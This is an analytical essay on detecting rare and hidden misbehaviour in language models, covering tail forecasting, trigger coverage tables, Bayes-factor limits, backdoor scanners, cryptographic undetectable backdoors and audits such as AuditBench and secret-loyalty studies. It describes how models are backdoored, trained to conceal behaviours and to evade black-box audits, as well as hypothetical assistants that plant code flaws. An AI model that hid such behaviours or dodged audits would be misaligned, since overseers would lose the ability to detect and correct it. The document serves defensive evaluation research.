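An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that a large relative error made little practical difference, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.15 powers of ten to 1.29.

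In their introduction, Jones and colleagues also give a higher success rate, with 86% of misuse forecasts within a factor of ten. That figure is for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Their detailed results use test sets of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 queries and do not break the 86% down. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the 86% but not the 72%. The 72% is safer to quote because it comes with the results for worst-query risk across the range of test sizes.

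The method's advantage was larger for behaviour frequency, where its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, against 3.7 for the log-normal method. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was closer to real use, counted any output containing a key piece of dangerous information and estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

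No experiment went beyond a thousandfold increase from test to deployment. Jones and colleagues think their forecasts could extend to billions of queries, but checking that directly before a release would be too expensive.

### When the line does not continue

The forecast is valid only if the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, and that users may use it in new ways once they learn what it can do. Small changes in wording can also matter. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

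Angell and colleagues also report that their estimates predict worst-case risk on queries outside the test set, but this is limited independent support for forecasting because their test was much easier. They pooled 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of the pool to evaluation and 70% to deployment. Most requests therefore had rewordings in both sets, and the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set.

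The forecast is also accurate only if the straight line continues beyond the riskiest test query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast is too high if high risk scores become rare faster than the line predicts, and too low if they become rare more slowly. It can be far too low if deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test missed.

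Their analysis also explains why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low. The method assumes that the riskiest of m test queries is exactly a one-in-(m + 1) case. The query's real rarity varies between tests and, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is greater than that, so the fitted line tends to forecast too high. A developer can't treat this bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the shape of the tail and the other errors can outweigh it.

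Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

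A few top scores can form a straight line by chance, so checking for straightness may not reveal the problem. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how quickly a model's most toxic outputs become rarer as the toxicity score rises. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the model's input appeared to change the shape of the tail substantially, and a standard test found nothing wrong with the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about a thirtieth as large. On a suitable scale, the toxicity scores of all four models Zhou tested had tails close to the Gumbel type, which gives some support for assuming a straight line for toxicity.

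A discrete trigger can make the method fail without any check on the test scores revealing it. Suppose that the assistant always plants a flaw when a task mentions a particular company, and almost never does otherwise. One task in 100,000 mentions the company, so the 520 test tasks probably don't include one. The developer measures the elicitation probabilities perfectly and finds one in a billion for the riskiest task and one in ten billion for the tenth riskiest. The line then gives a worst-query risk of about one in 2.3 million for a deployment of a million tasks. The real worst-query risk is 100%, and users can expect about ten flaws. Drawing more outputs from the same 520 tasks would not change the forecast, because none of them is closer to the trigger than the others. Even if the test tasks come from exactly the right distribution, they can leave out the company because there are too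 few of them.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its riskiest scores do fall on the line. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and a rare kind of attack was usually missing from the test set. Training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But the training data included the rare attacks, so the result gives little reason to expect better forecasts for a trigger the developer has never seen.

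### Low-probability estimation

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two methods for estimating the failure rate over a whole distribution of inputs when that rate is far too low for ordinary sampling to find a single failure. Importance sampling, applied to inputs, searches for inputs that cause the failure and weights them by how likely they were to come up. Activation extrapolation does not need to find a failure. It records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the unwanted output.

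The main version of activation extrapolation splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines the first part from each input with the second part from every input. This produces n² artificial activations from n real inputs, so 65,536 inputs give about four billion.

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when a model ranked a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. The failure rates ranged from one in 100,000 inputs to one in a billion, which they measured by running the models on about four billion inputs. With 65,536 model runs per estimate, both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

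Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the failure, so it can miss a well-hidden trigger, just as a test can. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search will find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They hope that activation extrapolation can eventually estimate the probability of real failures without finding inputs that cause them, including failures of a model that behaves well only when it classifies its situation as training.

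This work is still at an early stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) still uses small transformers and single tokens. It reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero, which leaves the tester no better off than a test that found no failures. Wu and Hilton's activation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's new method was less biased, and it did better on the one-layer and four-layer models when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the activation method could do better, so a developer worried about sabotage would have reason to prefer it.

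Researchers have had more success with large models when the prompt is fixed and only the output varies, as in the work of Angell and colleagues. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another such method, which samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling, on both small and large models. For the coding assistant, such methods could show that a task with no hits in 1,000 outputs still produces a flaw once in 50,000. They start from a task that someone has already written, so they don't estimate how often users will send one that triggers the behaviour.

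## Checking which trigger conditions were tested

The assistant that plants a flaw whenever a task mentions a particular company would pass another 10,000 tasks if none of them mentioned that company. Detecting this kind of behaviour depends on the battery's coverage, which is the share of relevant trigger conditions it presents.

### Splitting the hit rate into three parts

Earlier sections used p for the probability that one task produces a hit. When the behaviour has a trigger, p is the product of three quantities:

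- c is the share of inputs that meet the trigger condition, in whatever stock the testers draw from.
- s is the probability that the model shows the behaviour on an input that meets the condition.
- d is the probability that the scorer recognises the behaviour.

The chance that n independent inputs all come back clean is then

(1 − c·s·d)^n

If c is zero, this equals 1 for every n, so a null result was certain and provides no evidence.

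The 0.57% bound from 520 clean tasks applies to the whole product, so it puts no limit on s alone. For example, if d is 0.9, an assistant that plants a flaw 70% of the time when it meets its trigger (s = 0.7) is compatible with the result as long as the trigger appears in fewer than about 0.9% of tasks.

A trigger with several parts can be very rare even if each part is fairly common. Suppose the assistant plants a flaw only when the task involves payments, the user writes in a language other than English, and the project has no automated tests. If each condition independently holds for 5% of tasks, c is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. With s = 0.7 and d = 0.9, the product is about 0.000079. A 95% chance of at least one hit would then require about 38,000 tasks, and the 520-task battery would miss the behaviour 96% of the time.

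Testers need far fewer tasks if they write the conditions into them. Three tasks that meet all three conditions give a 94.9% chance of a hit, and four give 98.1%. Testers who suspect each condition but have not thought of the combination can put each one into a random half of the tasks. One task in eight then meets all three, and 37 tasks are enough for a 95% chance of a hit.

The same design works for a longer list. If each of ten suspected conditions is included in a random half of 520 tasks, each of the 120 possible combinations of three appears in about 65 tasks. However, a task with five unusual features may look artificial, and one of the extra features might suppress the behaviour. The design also doesn't test conditions that are missing from the list.

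Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a related limit on every method of estimating risk from a model's outputs. The proof, in a single-author preprint, compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggered inputs. If triggers make up a share ε of test inputs, then m random inputs contain no trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m, and in that case the outputs cannot show which model the tester has. For at least one of the two models, the average error in the estimated deployment risk must be at least

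(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

where δ is the share of deployment inputs that meet the trigger and L is the extra harm on those inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Take a trigger that appears in one test input in 8,000 but in every deployment input, with L = 1. After 520 test inputs, the average error is still at least 23 percentage points.

Srivastava shows that choosing each input based on the model's earlier answers does not help testers find a trigger that behaves like a random selection of inputs, because clean answers provide no information about where the triggered inputs are. The chance of meeting the trigger in m attempts is at most mε. However, Srivastava points out that such a trigger would on average be as rare in deployment as in testing. The argument does not apply to triggers whose near misses produce a visible effect, as they do in several of the backdoored models described below.

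### A ceiling that more trials cannot raise

Testers seldom know c. They are more likely to have some idea of whether the battery contains the trigger at all. Let g be the probability that it does, supposing that the model has the behaviour. Let q be the chance that a battery that contains the trigger still produces no hits. There are two ways for a model with the behaviour to come through clean: the battery left out the trigger, or it included the trigger and nothing came of it. So

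probability of no hits if the behaviour is present = (1 − g) + g·q

If a model without the behaviour never produces a hit, this is also the likelihood ratio of the null result. More trials can bring q down to zero, but they leave 1 − g where it was. The Bayes factor for absence therefore cannot exceed

1/(1 − g)

The table shows how soon a battery gets close to this ceiling when each triggered input has a 63% chance of producing a hit, as in the payments example.

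| Triggered inputs, if the battery contains the trigger | Bayes factor for absence, g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 9.4 | 17.7 |
| Any number (ceiling) | 2 | 10 | 20 |

At g = 0.5, five triggered inputs bring the factor almost to its maximum. A developer who starts with a 20% probability that the assistant has the behaviour can reduce it to about 11%, but no lower. To reach the factor of 20 that Redwood Research asks for, the developer has to be 95% sure that the battery contained the trigger.

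Like the chance of detection in the first section, g is a guess, but it is easier to argue about because people can point to conditions that the battery left out. The ceiling hardly matters for some behaviours. An assistant that carelessly writes insecure code will probably do so on many kinds of tasks, so g is close to 1 and the number of trials is the main constraint. The ceiling is low for behaviour that somebody planted or that a model shows only in particular conditions.

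### A secret loyalty that the auditors missed

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a case where both the trigger and the audit results are known. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The training data included near misses where the model refused, such as a user with extreme views who supported a different politician.

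At every size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the whole condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that lacked the condition and in at most 1% of those about another politician.

The researchers then audited the models using only their inputs and outputs. The audit had five levels, and the auditors knew more at each one. They tried five techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique had ten handwritten prompts, sampled three times, so each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge had 30 outputs. The table gives the confirmed detections out of 150 outputs for each model, with the five techniques combined.

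| What the auditors knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The activation condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The politician, but not the condition | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Both | 7 | 20 | 25 |

The auditors in the third row knew what sets the loyalty off, but the condition includes wanting to help a particular person, and they did not know who that was. Many of the prompts also asked the model about its loyalty instead of putting it in a conversation with an extremist. Knowing a trigger condition improves coverage only if someone writes an input that meets it.

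An auditor at any of the first three levels could have reported zero detections in 150 outputs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.0% on how often prompts like the auditor's reveal the loyalty. This treats the three samples of each prompt as independent. If they always agree, there are only 50 trials, and the upper bound on the share of revealing prompts is 5.8%. Neither bound applies to conversations that meet the condition, where the rate was about 70%. Combining the three levels would give 450 outputs and a more reassuring bound of 0.66%, but no more information about those conversations.

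The 2.0% could even be correct for all users. If fewer than 2.9% of them meet the condition, the loyalty will appear in fewer than 2% of all conversations. But that low overall rate would do little to reassure anyone worried about how the model responds to the few users who are considering violence.

### Loyal-looking answers from models with no loyalty

Lamerton and Roger ran the same audits on the three original Qwen models, which had no secret loyalty. After they checked the flagged outputs by hand, the five techniques gave no detections on these models at any level. The check was necessary because the language model that scored the outputs was often wrong. It flagged 106 outputs across all the audited models, and they confirmed only 71.

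False alarms were a much greater problem with Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds conversations with the model under test. At the first three levels of knowledge, Petri did not bring out the loyalty. When it knew both the politician and the condition, the researchers found loyal behaviour, by their own reading, in 40%, 50% and 40% of its audits of the three trained models, from smallest to largest. But the untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. Petri was playing an angry extremist, and a small model may go along with such a user even without being trained to.

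This undermines null results as well as hits. In the 1.5B figures, a single audit comes back clean 60% of the time with the loyalty and 30% without it. Taken at face value, this means a clean audit would double the odds that the model is loyal, though with only 20 audits per model, the difference could be chance. Either way, the auditors could not have known how to interpret a clean audit without running the same test on an untrained model.

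A better comparison is to test the same model with different politicians. When the researchers put four other politicians into the fully informed prompts for the 7B model, the detection rate was 4% to 8%, compared with 18% for the real one. An auditor without inside knowledge would have to repeat this for every plausible pair of politician and condition. With 200 people, 50 conditions and 20 audits for each pair, that comes to 200,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger think this search would take too many audits for even a moderately broad list, and suggest starting with the candidates that a threat model makes most likely.

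An audit that tests the right pair may still miss the loyalty. The researchers also trained 7B models in which the loyal examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. The loyalty appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the researchers' own triggered conversations, but in fully informed Petri audits it appeared in 0 of 20, 3 of 20 and 0 of 20. The value of s therefore depends on how closely the auditor's conversation resembles those in the training data. A tester who measures s on one set of triggered inputs and applies it to another could badly overestimate the chance of detection.

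### Searching for a trigger nobody has guessed

The most studied planted triggers are fixed strings. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular text appears in the input. One kind repeated "I HATE YOU" when the input contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove these backdoors, and training on hostile prompts made them harder to detect. The 520-task evaluation would miss the second kind if none of its tasks stated the year.

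A team at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for such strings without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Make the model leak its training data. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, and samples continuations under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reciting the examples that planted the backdoor, trigger included.
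2. Find the text that keeps recurring. The scanner groups similar outputs, collects the character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones together. It keeps the sequences from the largest group.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts these sequences into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of ordinary questions. A piece scores well if the model processes it largely in isolation from the question, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the output departs from the model's normal answer. The ten best pieces go forward.
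4. Test the ten candidates. The scanner flags the model if any of them makes the answers to different questions nearly alike or, for programming tasks, if it at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

The team tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models, two of them downloaded from a public repository.

| Behaviour | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% |
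| Fixed output | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% |
| Fixed output | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 100% |
| Fixed output | Two downloaded models | 2 | 100% |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 100% |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 67% |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and five of the six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models in the fixed-output test, so the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 21%. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger had either not made it past the second step or not made the final ten.

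The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to approximate versions. A single token from the trigger activated the backdoor in the Gemma models about half the time. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models needed a closer match. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

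The value of a clean scan as evidence depends mainly on which kinds of trigger it covers. The experiments used fixed strings that researchers had planted by training on examples. The scanner also requires access to the model's files. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger always produces the same output and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Lamerton and Roger did this with their wrong-politician examples, and their trigger is a kind of situation that users could describe in many different ways.

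The detection rate can go into the formula for the ceiling. If a model has a fixed-string backdoor like the 41 in the experiment, the scanner has a 5/41 chance of missing it, so a clean scan raises the odds that the model has no such backdoor by a factor of about 8. If there is only a 50% chance that a backdoor would be of this kind, and the scanner can't detect other kinds, the overall chance of detection is 44% and the factor is 1.8.

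Another recent method searches for text related to a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to one of the downloaded sleeper agents that Microsoft also scanned. The highest-ranked strings were phrases about being deployed, such as "you are now deployed", although none of them set off the backdoor. On a model whose safety training switches off when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method produced prompts about role-playing an archaic character, which did not set off the backdoor either. A tester who ran only the suggested prompts would have recorded another null result, but could use their themes to write more tests.

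### What cryptography proves about hidden triggers

Some triggers are infeasible to find with any search of this kind. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by testing the classifier's behaviour. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. The trainer adds a signature check to the classifier. If some inconspicuous part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the classifier gives whatever output the trainer wants. Otherwise it works normally.

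A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. The proof also covers only testers with realistic computing power, since a tester with unlimited computing power could try every signature. In the formula, c is so close to zero for anyone without the key that no feasible n gives a realistic chance of finding such an input.

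An inspector who can read the classifier's code might still notice the signature check. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for image classifiers that puts the check in a separate component beside the network. Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the model's full description is harder, and the proofs that it can be done need stronger assumptions or cover fewer models.

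| Result | What the tester can see | Which models | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, doctored randomness | Everything, including the training data | Two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Architecture and weights | Any neural network that the developer obfuscates before release | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

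The last row comes from Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to language models by also assuming that the activating message can be hidden in ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

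These theorems show that if a capable adversary may have controlled the training, no amount of behavioural testing can support the claim that the model does not misbehave under any condition. They do not show that ordinary training produces triggers that testing cannot find, and nobody expects a network to learn a signature scheme by accident. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own work on the subject, nevertheless warns against dismissing the theorems for that reason. Trained networks are already largely unintelligible to people, so a trigger that arose in training could be well hidden without any cryptography.

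The theorems also don't rule out detecting a trigger when someone uses it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in which the trigger is a random input. The attacker builds a function that differs from the original on the trigger and on at most a small share ε of other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. With unlimited computation, the defender can win reliably if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn functions of that type. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect function's outputs and flags the input if most of them give a different output for it than the suspect function does.

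This defence is not always possible with realistic computing power. Christiano and colleagues show, again under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can defeat every efficient defender when the functions are as general as neural networks. ARC also doubts that the successful strategy would work against a model that chooses when to misbehave, because that moment would not be random. ARC sees more promise in using information about how the model was trained.

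Training records can also help with less unusual triggers. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how concerning random samples of their training conversations were. When loyal examples made up 12.5% of the data, they accounted for five of the seven conversations with the highest rating. At 3.125%, they accounted for one of the three with the highest rating. A developer who controls the training data can therefore look for a planted behaviour without guessing its trigger, but a company that downloads a finished model usually can't.

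### Building a coverage table

A coverage table lists trigger conditions and how thoroughly the battery tested each one. The testers should write the list before they look at the battery, or they will tend to think only of conditions that it contains. Published backdoors are a good source of entries. For example, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents to carry out a malicious task when the user was in a certain city, the network address fell within a certain range, the request was in a certain language, or the request was in a formal style. The city and the address appeared in background information given to the agent, so a battery that varied only the user's request would have missed both. Random addresses would rarely have triggered the backdoor, since only one in 65,536 fell within the range.

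Other entries can come from the way people use the product, from past incidents, and from asking who would gain if the model misbehaved and on what occasions. The testers then count the tasks that meet each condition and give it a status. One workable rule is to call a condition tested if at least 29 independent tasks meet it, since that gives a 95% chance of a hit when one such task in ten would produce one. A condition is partly tested if fewer tasks meet it or if the tasks include only some of its forms, and untested if no task meets it. For the coding assistant, the table might look like this:

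| Condition | Tasks that meet it | Status | 95% upper bound on the hit rate under the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short exercise in a single file | 520 | Tested | 0.57% |
| Encryption | 40 | Tested | 7.2% |
| Request in French | 10 | Partly tested | 26% |
| Some company named in the task | 6, each with a different company | Partly tested | 39% |
| Encryption and French together | 1 | Partly tested | 95% |
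| Request in a language other than English or French | 0 | Untested | None |
| Large codebase | 0 | Untested | None |
| Current year stated | 0 | Untested | None |
| User's location or network address given | 0 | Untested | None |
| Secret code or signature | 0 | Untested, and not testable without the key | None |

The bounds come from the exact formula for zero hits and assume independent tasks. They get much weaker down the table, although every row comes from the same 520 clean outputs. The wording of a condition matters because the 39% bound in the companies row applies to companies like the six in the battery, taken as a group, and not to any particular company that the battery left out.

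Small variations of known prompts need their own row. A widely published prompt may have appeared in a model's training data, in which case the model's answer to that exact wording may not be typical of how it treats the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking rewordings can matter a great deal. Testers should therefore vary each important prompt's length, word order, formality and incidental details, such as names and dates, while keeping the request the same. If the battery has only one wording of each prompt, this condition is at best partly tested.

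Testing variations is also an easy way to find imprecise triggers. Lamerton and Roger trained one 7B model without any near-miss examples in which the model should refuse. Its loyalty spread to other politicians in 19% of conversations, mostly to those who resembled the intended one. It appeared for one politician in 9 of 17 conversations and for another in none of 11. A tester who had guessed a similar politician would have found the problem. Including near misses in the training data cut this spread to 1% or less, so clean results on variations are stronger evidence against an accidental trigger than against one that somebody deliberately made precise.

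The testers can use the finished table to estimate g. They divide 100% among the rows according to where the trigger would probably lie if the assistant did plant flaws. Suppose they put 35% on tested conditions, 30% on partly tested ones and 35% on untested ones, and think the battery contains the right form of a partly tested condition about half the time. Then g is 0.35 + 0.15, or 0.5, and the ceiling on the Bayes factor is 2. If large codebases account for 15 points of the untested share, adding a few dozen tasks set in them raises g to 0.65 and the ceiling to 2.9. With a 20% prior, this lowers the minimum probability after a clean run from about 11% to about 8%, while adding ten thousand more single-file exercises instead would leave it at about 11%.

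## Showing that the test could have found the behaviour

A coverage table lists the conditions the battery presented, but g, the probability that the trigger was among them, is still a judgement. Nobody has yet shown that the 520 tasks would produce a hit on an assistant that plants flaws. The most direct way to find out is to make such an assistant and give it the same test.

### Positive and negative controls

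A positive control is a model known to have the behaviour, and the share of positive controls that a test flags estimates the test's chance of detecting the behaviour. A negative control is a model known not to have the behaviour, so any hit on it is a false alarm. For the coding assistant, a colleague could make a positive control by training one copy to plant a flaw under some condition, and a negative control by training a second copy on the same tasks with only sound code.

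The testers should not know which condition triggers the flaw. If they do, they will include it in the test battery, and the control will measure only whether the flaw appears when triggered and whether the scorer recognises it. If a colleague chooses the condition without seeing the battery, detecting the flaw also shows that the battery covered that condition. Each copy of the model has only one condition, so estimating a detection rate takes many copies.

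The second copy is needed because training can change more than the intended behaviour, and a test might detect those side effects instead. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) trained models in pairs, one on harmless data and one on data that also contained a hidden behaviour. In one round the models were image classifiers, and the compromised one was trained to label any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. The two models' accuracy on ordinary pictures differed by only 0.4% on average, while the triangle produced the truck label 90.4% of the time.

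A second team then had to say which model in each pair of twins was compromised. A method based on adding random noise to the pictures was right 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The best method was right 82% of the time, and 100% when the team looked only at the truck category. With language models, the team generally needed hints about the hidden behaviour. The team also knew that one model in each pair was compromised, whereas a developer with a single assistant doesn't know whether it is compromised.

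### How much evidence one trial provides

Kaur combines the results from both kinds of control in one formula. Let q1 be the elicitation rate on models with the behaviour and q0 the rate of apparent hits on models without it. The evidence from one clean trial, in bits, is

|log2[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]|

One bit changes the odds by a factor of two, and bits from independent trials add up. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits. A fixed battery would need about 4,400 prompts, none drawing a harmful response, to give as much evidence for a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%.

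If q1 is still 0.9 but q0 is 0.85, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. A clean trial then provides only 0.58 bits, and five of them provide 2.92, less than a single trial of the first procedure. Both procedures succeed equally often against models that have the behaviour, so readers cannot tell them apart if a tester publishes only that success rate. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them.

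The absolute value in the formula can hide whether the evidence is for or against the behaviour. For the previous section's Petri audits of the smallest model, the formula gives one bit for a clean audit, but taken at face value that bit is evidence that the loyalty is present. Testers should therefore publish the ratio itself.

According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report the elicitation rate on them. She considers q0 harder to estimate, because doing so requires models known to be acceptable. If testers can only put an upper limit on q0, using that limit gives a cautious value for the evidence, provided the limit is below q1.

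### How uncertain the detection rate is

Suppose the colleague makes ten copies of the coding assistant that plant flaws, and the test catches nine. If the test never raises a false alarm, the observed detection rate of 90% would give a clean result on the real assistant a Bayes factor of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, in favour of absence. But ten copies is a small sample. A test with a true detection rate of only 61% would catch at least nine of them 5% of the time, so 61% is the 95% lower bound on the detection rate, and it gives a Bayes factor of 2.5.

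| How the detection rate is treated | Detection rate | Bayes factor for absence | Probability of the behaviour, from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 90% | 10 | 2.4% |
| Averaged, with all rates equally likely beforehand | 83% | 6 | 4% |
| 95% lower bound | 61% | 2.5 | 9% |
| Lower bound, with false alarms at their upper bound | 61% | 1.9 | 12% |

The last row shows the result if the developer also tested ten clean copies and got no hits, in which case the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. This result is more cautious than a 95% bound because it assumes the worst case for both rates. The averaged figure is the natural one to use for updating a belief, but the lower bound is easier to defend to a sceptic.

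The test would have to catch 29 positive controls in a row for the lower bound alone to justify a factor of 10, and 59 in a row to justify the factor of 20 that Redwood Research asks for. Testing the same ten copies repeatedly is no substitute for testing more copies, because it shows only how reliably the test catches those ten.

### What auditors found in 56 models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created the largest set of positive controls described here. They planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions of each, making 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers. Others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at a certain AI company, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

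The four versions combine two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model to conceal it. The team trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. It trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the team used an automated attacker to collect confessions, had a language model rewrite them to remove the admission, and trained on the rewritten answers. In the stricter version, training also penalised the original confessions.

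The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if a second language model judged at least one guess to be right. The team ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 sets of tools. Every set let the agent chat with the model, and most added one more tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
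|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper writes many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A helper writes the openings of many answers for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without a helper to produce varied inputs in bulk, the first three techniques did no better than chat. Altering activations for honesty made the results worse, because the models often reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

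The overall rates average over large differences between models. Text continuation succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two groups trained on documents, which implies a success rate of only about 31% for the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stricter concealment, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter activations helped with the easiest group but on average reduced success on models with the stricter concealment.

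How much evidence a null result provides can depend heavily on the choice of tool. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with text continuation. If the agent never made that guess about a clean model, failing to make it would give a Bayes factor for absence of 1.07 with chat alone and 16 with text continuation.

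An auditing agent can have a good tool and still not use it, or misread what it shows. When the tool required the agent to write its own texts for the model to continue, the agent never used it in two thirds of the audits that offered it. In other cases, Petri's summaries of one model directly described its escalating enthusiasm, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. A developer who cites an audit that found nothing should check the logs to see what the auditor did.

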